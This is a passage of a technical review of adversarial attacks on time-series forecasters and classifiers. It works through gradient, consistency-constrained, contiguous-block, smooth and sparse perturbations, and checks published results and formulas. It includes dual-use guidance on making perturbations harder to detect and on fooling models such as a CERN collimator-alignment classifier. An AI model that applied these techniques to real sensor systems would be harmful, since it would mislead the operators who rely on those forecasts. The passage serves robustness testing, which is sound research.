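Sign-based attacks discard the size of the gradient. An older image attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) keeps it, and treats the perturbation as something to optimise directly, in the way that training optimises weights. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapted this attack to forecasting and added a term for frequency. They used the discrete Fourier transform, written F below, which breaks a sequence into waves of different frequencies. For a target forecast y*, the attack minimises

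L = λ · L_freq + (1 − λ) · L_time

L_time = ‖δ‖₂ + MSE(f(x + δ), y*)

L_freq = |F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y*)|

MSE is the mean squared error. In both losses, the first term keeps the altered input close to the original and the second pulls the forecast towards the target. The change to each normalised reading is still capped at 0.25, so this is a point-wise attack, but the loss discourages changes to the input's main periodic patterns. The formula for L_freq here follows the published algorithm. The equation in the text of *Fre-CW* has the clean forecast in place of the target, which would work against the attack.

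The target was the true future raised by a tenth of its absolute value. On ETTm1, a set of readings from an electricity transformer, PatchTST's clean forecasts were on average 0.358 away from this target. FGSM cut the distance to 0.264 and PGD to 0.262. Direct optimisation without the frequency term cut it to 0.210, and the full method to 0.198. Most of the full method's improvement over PGD came from the optimiser, as it did in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and model that Feng and colleagues tested. The frequency term helped in all twelve, usually by a little.

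When the aim was only to worsen the forecast, the results were mixed. On ETTh2, the full method left PatchTST with a mean absolute error of 0.552, against 0.514 for PGD, but on ETTh1 PGD caused the larger error, 0.531 against 0.498. Feng and colleagues write that their method outperformed the baselines in this test, but their ETTh1 figures contradict this.

*TSFAdv*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses frequency information in black-box attacks, where queries are limited. Estimating a gradient by raising one reading at a time takes 97 queries for a 96-step window, so a 200-query budget would allow only two estimates. *TSFAdv* instead uses natural evolution strategies, a technique that estimates a gradient from the outputs for randomly altered inputs, and guides it by how sensitive forecasters are to changes in the strength and timing of different frequencies. Across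 seven forecasting architectures and with 200 queries, it reports median improvements in attack performance of 38.78% on a measure of distorted shape and 26.47% on a measure of wrong slopes. Because these are gains on trajectory measures, they cannot be compared with the increases in squared error that other papers report.

### Which version of the data to attack

Many models first normalise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standard attack software changes the normalised values that the network receives. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce inputs that no recording could yield. For example, adding 0.1 to every normalised value gives the window a mean of 0.1, but a normalised window always has a mean of zero. Adding a constant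 to the raw readings would have no effect, because the normalisation subtracts it again.

Their classifier helps operators of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, align a crystal that deflects stray particles. It reads two channels from radiation monitors while the crystal rotates. When the researchers ran PGD naively on the network's own input, the software counted only 9.5% of the 296 test windows as withstanding the attack. They then passed each altered window through the real processing steps and discarded those that broke their limits on plausible noise, which raised the figure to 76.7%. When they instead attacked the raw signal and backpropagated through the normalisation, the software's figure and the checked figure were both 79.4%.

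Normalisation also matters when windows overlap. Each window has its own mean and spread, so one altered reading becomes a different number in each normalised window. To keep the reading consistent across windows, a tester has to set its value in the raw series.

### Contradictory changes to one reading

The attacks so far treat each window as a separate input, so they can give the same reading different values in different windows. For example, in the earlier temperature record, 12, 14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18, 20, the 17 appears in three of the three-step windows given to the simple forecaster, which weights the readings by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, latest first.

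| Window | Forecast | Next recorded value | Gradient at the 17 | Change that increases the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, **17** | 15.5 | 16 | −0.6 | lower it |
| 13, **17**, 16 | 16.0 | 15 | +0.6 | raise it |
| **17**, 16, 15 | 15.5 | 18 | −0.5 | lower it |

The attacker wants to lower the first and third forecasts, which are already too low, and raise the second, which is already too high. With a limit of 0.4, attacking each window separately sets the same thermometer reading to 16.6, 17.4 and 16.6. This raises the sum of the three squared errors from 7.5 on clean data to 8.25, but no single record can produce that result because it holds only one value for that reading.

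Su and colleagues fix this by choosing one change for each time step, using the sum of the gradients from all the windows that contain it. Here the sum is −0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the attacker lowers the 17 to 16.6 in every window. The total squared error rises by 0.27 to 7.77, instead of by 0.75, but an attacker could actually cause this increase.

Adding the gradients gives more weight to windows where the reading matters more. If the gradients had been −0.1, +0.6 and −0.1, lowering the reading would still have helped the attacker in two of the three windows, but the sum would have been positive, so the attacker would have raised it.

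A real attack changes every reading, and each change alters the errors that the other changes depend on. Su and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation. In each iteration they apply the current changes to the whole series, cut it into windows, compute one gradient per window, and add up the entries that belong to the same time step. With pₜ for the change at step t and vₜ for the recorded value, the update is

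gₜ = sum of ∂Lᵢ/∂vₜ over all windows i that contain step t

mₜ ← μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

pₜ ← clip(pₜ + α · sign(mₜ) · |vₜ|, −ε|vₜ|, ε|vₜ|)

This is MI-FGSM with the summed gradient instead of one window's gradient, and with a limit that scales with the reading. The published update multiplies by vₜ rather than |vₜ|, which would reverse the direction of the change for every negative reading. The definition of the limit uses |vₜ|, so the update was presumably meant to as well. The attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary iterated attack, since each iteration still needs only one gradient per window.

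Fink and colleagues independently found the same requirement for their classifier. They optimised a single perturbation across windows 190 to 205 of one recording, which changed the classifier's output from "channeling" (good alignment) to "partial well" throughout that range. They present this as a proof of concept.

### What consistency costs the attacker

Su and colleagues attacked four forecasters (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer) on three datasets, which cover an electricity transformer (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic. Each model read 96 steps and predicted the next 96, and the 10% limit applied to each reading. The table shows how much the squared error rose, averaged over the four models, when the attacker had access to the model's gradients.

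| Attack | ETT | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| BIM | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 6.4% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Su and colleagues | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |

iTransformer accounts for much of the electricity average. Its error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by between 14.8% and 24.2%.

The comparison also depends on how Su and colleagues made the older attacks consistent. Those attacks produce up to 96 conflicting changes for each reading, and Su and colleagues kept one at random. In the temperature example, a random choice lowers the 17 two times out of three, which adds 0.27 to the total error, and raises it one time out of three, which subtracts 0.13. The average increase is 0.14, about half of what the summed gradient achieves. Averaging the conflicting changes or taking a majority vote would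 probably have made a stronger baseline, and in this example a vote gives the same answer as the sum. The table therefore shows that summing beats a random choice, but not that it beats every simple way of resolving the conflicts.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the summing, since a single iteration achieved nearly the full effect in a test of SegRNN on the ETT data.

Su and colleagues also let the older attacks change each window freely, using TimesNet and the traffic data. FGSM then raised the squared error by 85.9%, compared with 3.8% under the random choice. The strongest attack, an earlier one designed for forecasting, raised it by 105.3%, while Su and colleagues' own consistent attack raised it by 15.5%. A tester who attacks each window separately could therefore report more than five times the damage done by the best consistent attack in this study.

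In those figures, FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM all raised TimesNet's error by exactly 85.88%, and their transfer results are also identical. Ten steps of ε/10 give the same result as one step of ε only if almost every gradient sign stays the same throughout, which would be surprising in a neural network. If the iterated attacks, BIM and MI-FGSM, were not working properly, the unrestricted figures are too low, and requiring consistency weakens the attack more than the comparison indicates.

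The damage from unrestricted attacks was also specific to the model. The FGSM perturbations that raised TimesNet's error by 85.9% raised the error of the other three models by an average of only 0.17%, compared with 0.87% for the consistent perturbations. Su and colleagues observed that their perturbations looked alike whichever model they came from, while those from MI-FGSM differed from model to model. They conclude that summing over many windows finds weaknesses that the models share, though on this dataset very little of the damage carried over to other models. They also describe their perturbations as smoother, even though they did not add an explicit smoothness penalty, as some other attacks do.

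### A stored record, not a live feed

The summed gradient uses later data, so Su and colleagues' attack suits someone editing a stored record, not an attacker on a live feed. In the temperature example, the decision to lower the 17 depended on the later readings of 16, 15 and 18.

Even with a stored record, the evaluator has to keep a clean copy, because each reading is both an input to later forecasts and the correct answer for earlier ones. Su and colleagues alter readings only as inputs. Scoring the forecasts against the altered record would give a different error.

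*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, by Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, lists three limits on an attacker who works on live data: windows share readings, past readings can't be changed, and future readings are unknown. Su and colleagues' attack satisfies only the first, because it revises the whole series in every iteration and assumes the true future values are known. Miermont and colleagues' attacker changes only the newest reading and has to forecast future readings before deciding whether to raise or lower it.

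## Changing a contiguous stretch of time

Window-wise attacks model an attacker who can change more than the newest reading but much less than the whole record. For example, someone who interferes with a motion sensor for two seconds changes only the readings from those two seconds. According to Kurniawan and colleagues, activity-recognition systems take 20 to 200 readings per second, so this attacker alters 40 to 400 consecutive time steps. On an hourly electricity meter, two seconds would cover at most one reading.

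### Start, length and shape

The attacker picks the first changed step a, the length w, a shape s and a height h:

δₜ = h · sₜ₋ₐ₊₁ for t from a to a + w − 1, and δₜ = 0 elsewhere

The simplest shape is a constant block, where every entry of s is 1. Three numbers then define the attack, few enough for a tester to try every option. In a 96-step window, a 12-step block of fixed height has 85 possible positions and two possible signs, so a tester can cover them all with 170 queries and without gradients.

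A constant block is also weaker than a point-wise attack. With a limit of 0.1 per step, the best point-wise attack on the linear forecaster with weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6) moved the forecast by 0.165. A constant block can move it by at most 0.1, by raising the last two readings by 0.1. Extending that block back by one step cuts the shift to 0.07 because the added step has a negative weight, and a block over all six steps gives 0.065. Adding steps to a constant block can therefore weaken the attack, which cannot happen when the attacker chooses each sign separately.

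The best position also depends on the shape of the perturbation. Steps four and five have weights −0.3 and 0.4. Lowering step four and raising step five by 0.1 each moves the forecast by 0.07, while raising both moves it by only 0.01. For a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights. An attacker adding a constant block should therefore look for the stretch where the sum of the gradients is largest in absolute value. If the attacker can choose the sign at each step, they should sum the absolute values of the gradients instead.

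### A penalty on differences

The other way to tie neighbouring changes together is to let an optimiser choose the shape and make differences between neighbours costly. The smooth attack of Pialla and colleagues minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α · ‖δ‖₂ + λ · (|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + … + |δ_T − δ_{T−1}|)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted class probabilities have moved from those for the clean series. The minus sign makes the optimiser increase it. The second term keeps the perturbation small, and the third, a fused lasso penalty, keeps neighbouring changes similar. The method uses no Gaussian process, which settles the earlier disagreement about it. The penalty applies to the whole series, so a tester who wants to perturb only one window must also fix δ at zero outside it.

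The table compares four six-step perturbations, all with a largest change of 0.4.

| Shape | δ | Sum of differences | Sum of squared bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | 4.0 | 10.24 |
| Spike | (0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Block | (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Bump | (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.20 |

With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.0 for the sawtooth and 0.8 for each of the other three shapes. The penalty sums the same differences that Kurniawan and colleagues average in their smoothness score, so it has the same weakness. It discourages sawteeth but allows sudden jumps.

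The three shapes do differ in the last column. The bend at step t is δₜ₋₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₊₁, which is zero wherever the changes follow a straight line. Pialla and colleagues used the average squared bend to compare how smooth the finished series were, but did not use it in the attack itself. A tester who wants rounded changes could penalise bends directly.

### What smoothing costs the attacker

Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, on all 128 datasets of the 2018 UCR archive, with μ, α and λ all set to 1. Overall, the smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM run for 1,000 iterations with a cap of 0.1, and on most datasets its perturbations had a smaller Euclidean norm.

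The comparison with BIM does not isolate the effect of smoothing. Without the smoothness penalty, the same attack succeeded more often on almost every dataset, and on the two datasets where the researchers varied λ, success fell as λ rose. Gu and colleagues also found that the smooth attack outperformed BIM, in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, but they did not test it without the penalty.

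Pialla and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a small neural network trained to tell perturbed series from clean ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM, 56.5% for the unsmoothed attack and 54.5% for the smooth one. Smoothing lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, and the detector was weak. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, trained a simpler detector on two statistics of how irregular a series is. Its average accuracy for BIM with the same cap was 78% to 87%, depending on the model under attack. A score near 50% from one detector is therefore poor evidence that a perturbation is hard to detect.

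The second defence was to retrain the classifier with smooth adversarial examples added to its training data. The attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, to zero on 72 of them. These zeros may overstate the improvement. The smooth attack has no hard cap on perturbation size and instead balances changing the prediction against the two penalties. If fooling the retrained model takes a larger perturbation, the penalties may outweigh the gain from changing the prediction. The optimiser would then leave the series almost unchanged, even though a larger smooth perturbation would fool the model. Lowering α raised the success rate in the researchers' tests on the original model. A tester should repeat the attack with smaller α and λ before calling the retrained model robust.

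A successful attack may also have changed the true class of the series. People can rarely tell the class of a series by looking at it, so Pialla and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead to check 22 datasets. On most of them, the classifier gave the majority of perturbed series the same class as before. On three, it put every perturbed series into a single class, so the neural network's changed predictions on those datasets may not have been mistakes.

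### Choosing the position and length

Gu and colleagues place their changes on a shapelet, a pattern in the training data whose presence best separates one class from another. In a test on heartbeat data with InceptionTime, choosing the shapelet over random segments of the same length mainly made the perturbation smaller. Its Euclidean length was 13.3, compared with 15.3 for random segments, while the success rate was nearly the same, at 82.6% compared with 81.9%.

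This was a weak test of whether position matters, because the stretch covered half the series. A randomly placed half overlaps any given half by 50% to 75% on average, depending on where that half lies, so the random segments often included much of the shapelet.

The attack also changes the rest of the series, by a tenth as much in Euclidean length. Its frequency filter then spreads the changes further, because removing slow waves, which extend over the whole series, alters every step. Even subtracting the average from the block (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) leaves a change of −0.13 at each of the four steps that had been zero. An attacker with only brief access could not produce such a perturbation.

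Kim and colleagues use the model's gradient to choose which time steps to change. They sum the gradient over five neighbouring steps and change only the stretches where the sum exceeds a threshold. In one example, changing five of 128 time steps was enough to fool a convolutional network. The published formula sums the gradients with their signs, so positive and negative values cancel. This would suit an attack that adds the same amount to every step in a stretch, but this attack chooses the sign of each change separately, so summing absolute values would fit it better.

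Random placement with the same number of changed points did worse than the proposed attack on every dataset. But the random version kept pieces of a BIM perturbation computed for the whole series, while the proposed attack computed its changes for the chosen steps. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the changes were computed rather than where they were placed.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the length of the stretches had little effect on how often the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. The rate was 50.3% for stretches of three steps, peaked at 52.9% for five and fell to 48.0% for thirteen. The researchers attribute the decline to longer stretches changing more points, which makes the attack easier to detect.

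Kurniawan and colleagues point out that battery capacity also restricts how much signal an attacker can inject into a wearable device. If the energy needed grows with the square of the change at each step, four steps at 0.2 take as much energy as one step at 0.4 but add up to twice the total change. An attacker with limited energy can therefore make a larger total change by spreading small changes over a long stretch, unless brief access forces a short one.

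### The jump at the edges

A constant block makes the series jump where the block starts and back where it ends. Whether the jumps are noticeable depends on the clean data. In the temperature record used earlier, neighbouring readings differ by one to four degrees, so a jump of 0.4 degrees would not stand out, though it would in a room with a steady temperature. Kurniawan and colleagues note that abrupt jumps in accelerometer readings are physically implausible and easy to detect.

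Tapering the block makes its edges less visible. Replacing (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) with (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) halves the jump at each end and, if the model gives the four steps equal weight, reduces the effect by a quarter. Kim and colleagues instead discourage changes larger than ε · σₜ / σ_max, where σₜ is the spread of the readings around step t and σ_max is its largest value. This limit is lower where the series is calm, so the attack mostly leaves those stretches unchanged.

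The smoothness penalty has to include the unchanged step on either side of the stretch, or it will miss the differences at the edges. In the four-step block in the table, all the differences inside the stretch are zero, so the whole penalty of 0.8 comes from the two edges.

When an altered stretch runs up to the newest reading, the forecaster's input contains only one boundary between altered and unaltered readings, at the start of the stretch. The second boundary appears when the next unaltered reading arrives, after the forecaster has made its prediction.

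### Random search with blocks

An attacker who sees only the model's output probabilities can look for a perturbation by trial and error. *Square Attack* (2019) does this for images by changing one randomly placed square at a time and keeping the changes that help. *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (Liu and Luo, 2024) replaces the squares with stretches of time. The attack starts by changing every time step by +ε or −ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a stretch, draws new random signs for it and queries the model. If the true class's probability falls relative to that of the most likely other class, the attack keeps the new signs. It sometimes keeps a worse result to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

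With ε = 0.05, the attack fooled InceptionTime on 40.3% of the series in OSU Leaf, a dataset of leaf outlines, and took an average of 429 queries per success. With ε = 0.2 on a dataset of hand gestures, it succeeded every time.

This attack is point-wise, although it searches in blocks. The final perturbation changes every time step by the full ε, and the signs at neighbouring steps are independent. In a 400-step series, the blocks shrink from 20 steps to one by query 200.

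The search's success may also be due more to luck than to the blocks. The search keeps a result that is worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 100 and falls by 1% per query. After 429 queries, T is still about 1.3, so the attack would keep a result that is worse by 0.1 (ten percentage points of probability) 93% of the time. If the published settings are correct, the search was still close to random when the average success occurred. At ε = 0.15 on two of the datasets, more than half of the successes took four queries or fewer, which suggests that random signs alone were often enough.

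On the gesture data, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 97.6% when the perturbation limit ε rose from 0.2 to 0.3. Every perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3, so the search must have missed some that work. For a black-box test of contiguous changes, trying a constant block at every position is simpler than this search and closer to what the tester wants to measure.

### One stretch in many windows

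An attacker with brief access can affect forecasts long afterward, because the altered readings stay in the forecaster's input until the window has moved past them. If the window has L steps and moves one step at a time, an altered stretch of w steps appears, at least in part, in L + w − 1 windows. With a 96-step window, twelve altered hourly readings would affect 107 successive forecasts.

The effect changes as the stretch moves through the window. If an attacker raises only two consecutive readings, each by 0.1, the six-weight forecaster's next seven forecasts change by 0.06, 0.10, 0.01, −0.025, −0.015, −0.01 and 0.01. Because this change raises some forecasts and lowers others, an attacker who wants a lasting error in one direction has to plan for all the windows together.

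Fink and colleagues changed a contiguous stretch of the input to the classifier that helps align a crystal at CERN. They optimised one perturbation that flipped the output for windows 190 to 205 of a recording. Each window starts one reading after the last, so the sixteen windows together span 15 more time steps than a single window. At the longest window length of 630, the altered stretch can therefore cover up to 645 time steps, not just 16.

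One part of the perturbation shifted both radiation monitors' readings together, by up to 0.10 standard deviations of each channel, and the other shifted each monitor's readings separately, by up to 0.02. This links the channels but not neighbouring time steps. Fink and colleagues define smoothness as the classifier's probabilities changing only slightly from one window to the next. They did not build this requirement into the attack, but the probabilities still changed gradually. Moving the window by one reading made little difference, possibly because the network averages its internal features over all positions before choosing a class.

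Operators follow the trend of the probabilities as the crystal rotates, so a run of errors matters more than a single one. They might dismiss one wrong window as a glitch, but sixteen in a row could hide the correct alignment and lead to an unnecessary repeat scan.

The experiment shows that such a run is possible within a plausible noise limit. It used one recording, chosen because it contained all three classes, and the researchers judged the result from a plot. It therefore does not establish how often the attack would work on other recordings, how long a run of errors could last, or whether random noise of the same size would have a similar effect. The attack also used the complete recording, so the experiment does not show that someone could do the same by interfering with the monitors during a scan.

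## Ranking time steps by gradient, masking and attention

In a sparse attack, the attacker chooses a few time steps to change, not necessarily adjacent ones. The usual shortcut is to give each step an importance score, based on how much changing it is estimated to move the output, and then change the k highest-scoring steps. The scores can come from the model's gradient, from masking one step at a time, or from the attention weights that some models compute.

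For forecasters, a much simpler rule is to change the latest steps. Zhang and colleagues found that steps closer to the forecast tend to be more vulnerable, so their attack follows this rule by default when it may change only part of the window. A score is worth computing only if it beats both this rule and a random choice at the same k. On a live feed, the attacker also has to choose when to act, and *INTARG* uses prediction intervals to help make that choice.

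### Scores from the gradient

The gradient score of a time step is the absolute value of the gradient at that step. For the linear forecaster with weights (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6), this score ranks the steps 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 3. With a limit of 0.1 per step, changing the top two moves the forecast by 0.10, which is 61% of the 0.165 from changing all six. Ranking by the signed gradient would put step 4 last, even though lowering that reading is the third most useful change.

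Ranking steps by gradient alone assumes that every step has the same limit. Under the rule of Su and colleagues, which allows each reading to change by 10%, a reading of 5 with a gradient of 0.6 can contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while a reading of 20 with a gradient of 0.4 can contribute 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The attacker should therefore rank steps by the gradient multiplied by the change allowed at each step.

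With several channels, the attacker has to combine the gradients at each time step into one score, and the right way to combine them depends on the budget. Suppose step A has gradients (0.5, 0, 0) in its three channels and step B has (0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

| Score | Step A | Step B | Budget it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.50 | 0.75 | each channel may change by up to ε |
| Euclidean length | 0.50 | 0.43 | the changes at one step may have a Euclidean length of up to ε |
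| Largest absolute value | 0.50 | 0.25 | only one channel may change |

In each case, the score multiplied by ε is the most that perturbing the step can change the output, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. As with neighbouring steps, adding the signed gradients would let positive and negative values cancel.

Gradient scores fail where a model saturates, meaning that its output stops responding to an input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of a reading and 1. If the reading is 2, the gradient is zero, although lowering the reading below 1 would change the output. Neural networks contain many such flat regions because the common ReLU function returns zero for every negative input. Saturation at the output is less harmful. When a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of that probability is about a ten-thousandth of the gradient of the raw score behind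 it. This factor is the same at every time step, so the ranking doesn't change unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero.

*Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) estimates gradients for black-box attacks by moving each entry both up and down by h, which takes two model calls per entry. With h = 0.0001, a standard value from image attacks, many estimates were exactly zero and success rates were low. Success usually rose with a larger h, mostly in one jump. The researchers attribute the zeros to ReLU, but their loss uses output probabilities, so a very confident model could have the same effect. Their remedy is to start with a large h and reduce it whenever an estimate is zero, which is odd because, by their own explanation, a zero estimate calls for a larger h.

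To save queries, one of their attacks learns a ranking of the entries as it runs. Every entry starts with a weight of 1. The attack updates the weights according to how much each entry has contributed to success, then uses its queries on the entries with high weights.

### Scores from masking

Masking replaces one time step with a neutral value b and measures how far the output moves:

mₜ = |f(x) − f(x with xₜ replaced by b)|

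When the model forecasts several values, the attacker can average the absolute changes in them. Masking each step of a 96-step window in turn takes 97 model calls, the same number as estimating a gradient. Masking three channels separately at each step would take 289.

For a linear forecaster, the masking score is |wₜ(xₜ − b)|, where wₜ is the weight and b is the replacement value, so the score depends on the choice of b. The table applies the six-weight forecaster to the six temperatures used earlier, whose mean is 15.5.

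| Step | Reading | Weight | Score, replaced by 0 | Score, replaced by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 13 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 16 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 1.50 |

Replacing readings with zero gives the same ranking as the gradient. Replacing them with the mean puts step two in second place because its reading, 13, is unusual, not because the forecaster is sensitive to it. An attacker who then changed steps two and six by 0.1 would move the forecast by 0.08 instead of 0.10. Replacing readings with zero can also be unreliable, because zero is the mean in a normalised window. The same masking code can therefore produce either ranking, depending on whether it runs before or after normalisation.

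Masking does detect saturated steps. In the model that uses the smaller of a reading and 1, replacing a reading of 2 with 0 changes the output by 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the neutral value to the actual one and multiplies by the distance, also gives 1. But an attacker who may change the reading by only 0.1 cannot affect the output, because 1.9 is still above 1. A step can therefore have a high masking score even though small perturbations there have no effect. Applying the planned change to one step at a time and measuring the damage is more direct, and takes the same number of model calls as masking.

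### The attack of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues built a sparse attack on forecasters around masking in *Small perturbations are enough* (2022). As Su and colleagues describe it, the attack has four stages:

1. Compute a dense perturbation with a single-step gradient attack. For the six-weight forecaster and an attacker who wants a higher forecast, this is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1).
2. Mask each time step in turn and record its importance score.
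3. Keep the changes at the highest-scoring steps. With k = 2 and the mean as the replacement value, these are steps two and six.
4. Reset all other steps to their clean values, which leaves (0, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1).

The masking stage comes from attacks on text, which score words in a similar way. The description by Su and colleagues does not specify the replacement value, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to choose one and should report it.

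The first stage differs from FGSM only in its loss, which is the mean absolute error instead of the mean squared error. When the model predicts one value, both losses give the same perturbation because their gradients have the same sign. When it predicts many values, the squared error gives more weight to predictions with larger errors, while the absolute error weights all predictions equally.

Wu and colleagues report that their attacks fooled LSTNet, a neural forecaster, as well as convolutional and recurrent models. They also report that the perturbations transferred between models and could be much smaller than those in earlier attacks. Wang, Liu and Zhu, in *Research on Adversarial Disturbance Based on Meteorological Time Series Data*, applied the method to weather records from Guangzhou for 1980 to 2020. Changing the 5% of steps with the highest scores had almost the same effect as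 changing every step.

That figure is striking, but it comes from a minor journal and depends as much on the forecasting model as on the ranking. If a model gave all steps equal weight, changing 5% of them would have 5% of the effect of changing them all, whichever steps the attacker chose. The Guangzhou models must therefore have relied on a small part of their input. In weather forecasting, that part could well be the most recent readings, in which case changing the latest 5% of steps would have worked about as well, without any masking.

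Newer results don't settle the question, because Su and colleagues included the dense first stage in their comparison but not the selection that follows it. On the transformer data, the first stage raised the squared error by 5.7% and the absolute error by 4.1% on average, compared with 6.1% and 3.9% for FGSM. As expected, each attack did slightly better on the loss it optimises.

Choosing steps separately for each window also causes a problem when a forecaster's windows overlap. Suppose the attack always changes the latest five steps of each 96-step window. As the window slides, every reading in the record is at some point among the latest five. The attack is sparse within each window, but it changes the whole record, and each reading has to be altered in five windows and clean in the other 91. A tester who wants a sparse change to a stored record can instead sum each reading's scores over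 all its windows, as Su and colleagues do with gradients, and choose the k readings with the highest totals.

### What an attention weight measures

An attention layer gives each time step a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. The weights can be used to rank the time steps without extra computation, but a large weight may not mean that the step matters.

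In the simplest possible case, each reading x serves both as the value to average and as the score that sets its weight:

aⱼ = e^(xⱼ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_T))

y = a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T

Raising xⱼ has two effects on y. It raises the value being averaged, which contributes aⱼ. It also moves weight towards step j and away from the others, which contributes aⱼ(xⱼ − y). The derivative is the sum of the two:

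∂y/∂xⱼ = aⱼ(1 + xⱼ − y)

For x = (0, 0.6, 2), the output y is 1.554.

| Step | Reading | Attention weight | Gradient | Change in y if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.098 | −0.054 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.178 | 0.008 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.724 | 1.046 | 1.167 |

All three scores rank step three first, but they differ on which step comes second. Step two has 1.8 times the attention weight of step one but only about a seventh of its gradient. Its gradient is small because raising the second reading lifts the average directly but also gives more weight to a below-average value, and these effects nearly cancel.

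Which ranking is better depends on the size of the attacker's budget. If the attacker may change one of the first two readings by up to 0.1, changing the first can move the output by 0.0057 and changing the second by only 0.0018, so the gradient ranking is correct. If the limit is 1, the first can move it by 0.064 and the second by 0.147, so the attention and deletion rankings are correct.

Choosing the wrong second step makes little difference here. With a limit of 0.1, changing steps three and one moves the output by 0.112, while changing steps three and two moves it by 0.108. The difference would be larger in a model where no single step dominates.

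### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers, mostly those who work on language, have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output. In the first of two tests in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, a form of masking that removes one word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For models that read the text with a recurrent network, average agreement across datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. For simpler models that process each word separately, agreement with the gradient ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

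The recurrent network is a more likely cause of these low numbers than the effect in the three-step example. The network mixes information from neighbouring words before it reaches the attention layer, so a large weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else. The example does not explain the numbers because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In the example, that leaves ∂y/∂xⱼ = aⱼ, which agrees perfectly with attention. An attacker's change passes through both the recurrent network and the attention weights, so an attacker should use the full gradient.

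In the second test, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They concluded that if such different weights produce the same output, neither set can be *the* reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights and adjusted them separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes them together with everything else. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

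They also tested whether ordinary attention weights carry useful information by giving them to a simple model that processes each word without its context. On a task of finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, this model had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.753 with the ordinary weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with weights from the model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with equal weights. On a similar task about anaemia, though, the weights from the model trained to attend differently did as well as the ordinary ones.

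The two sides disagree about what counts as an explanation, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that no theory settles the question. An attacker choosing time steps only needs to know whether attention agrees with the effect of changing an input, and both sides accept that in these models it often agreed poorly. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention for this purpose when methods designed to measure the influence of inputs exist.

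Wiegreffe and Pinter used an easy check that also works for time series: they trained the same models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights contributed almost nothing and a ranking based on them would be useless.

*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) points out that this debate was largely about recurrent language models, not forecasters. A more basic difficulty is that some forecasters have no attention weight for a single time step. PatchTST computes attention between patches of consecutive steps, and iTransformer computes it between channels. A model with several layers also has several sets of weights, and those in later layers refer to mixtures of steps.

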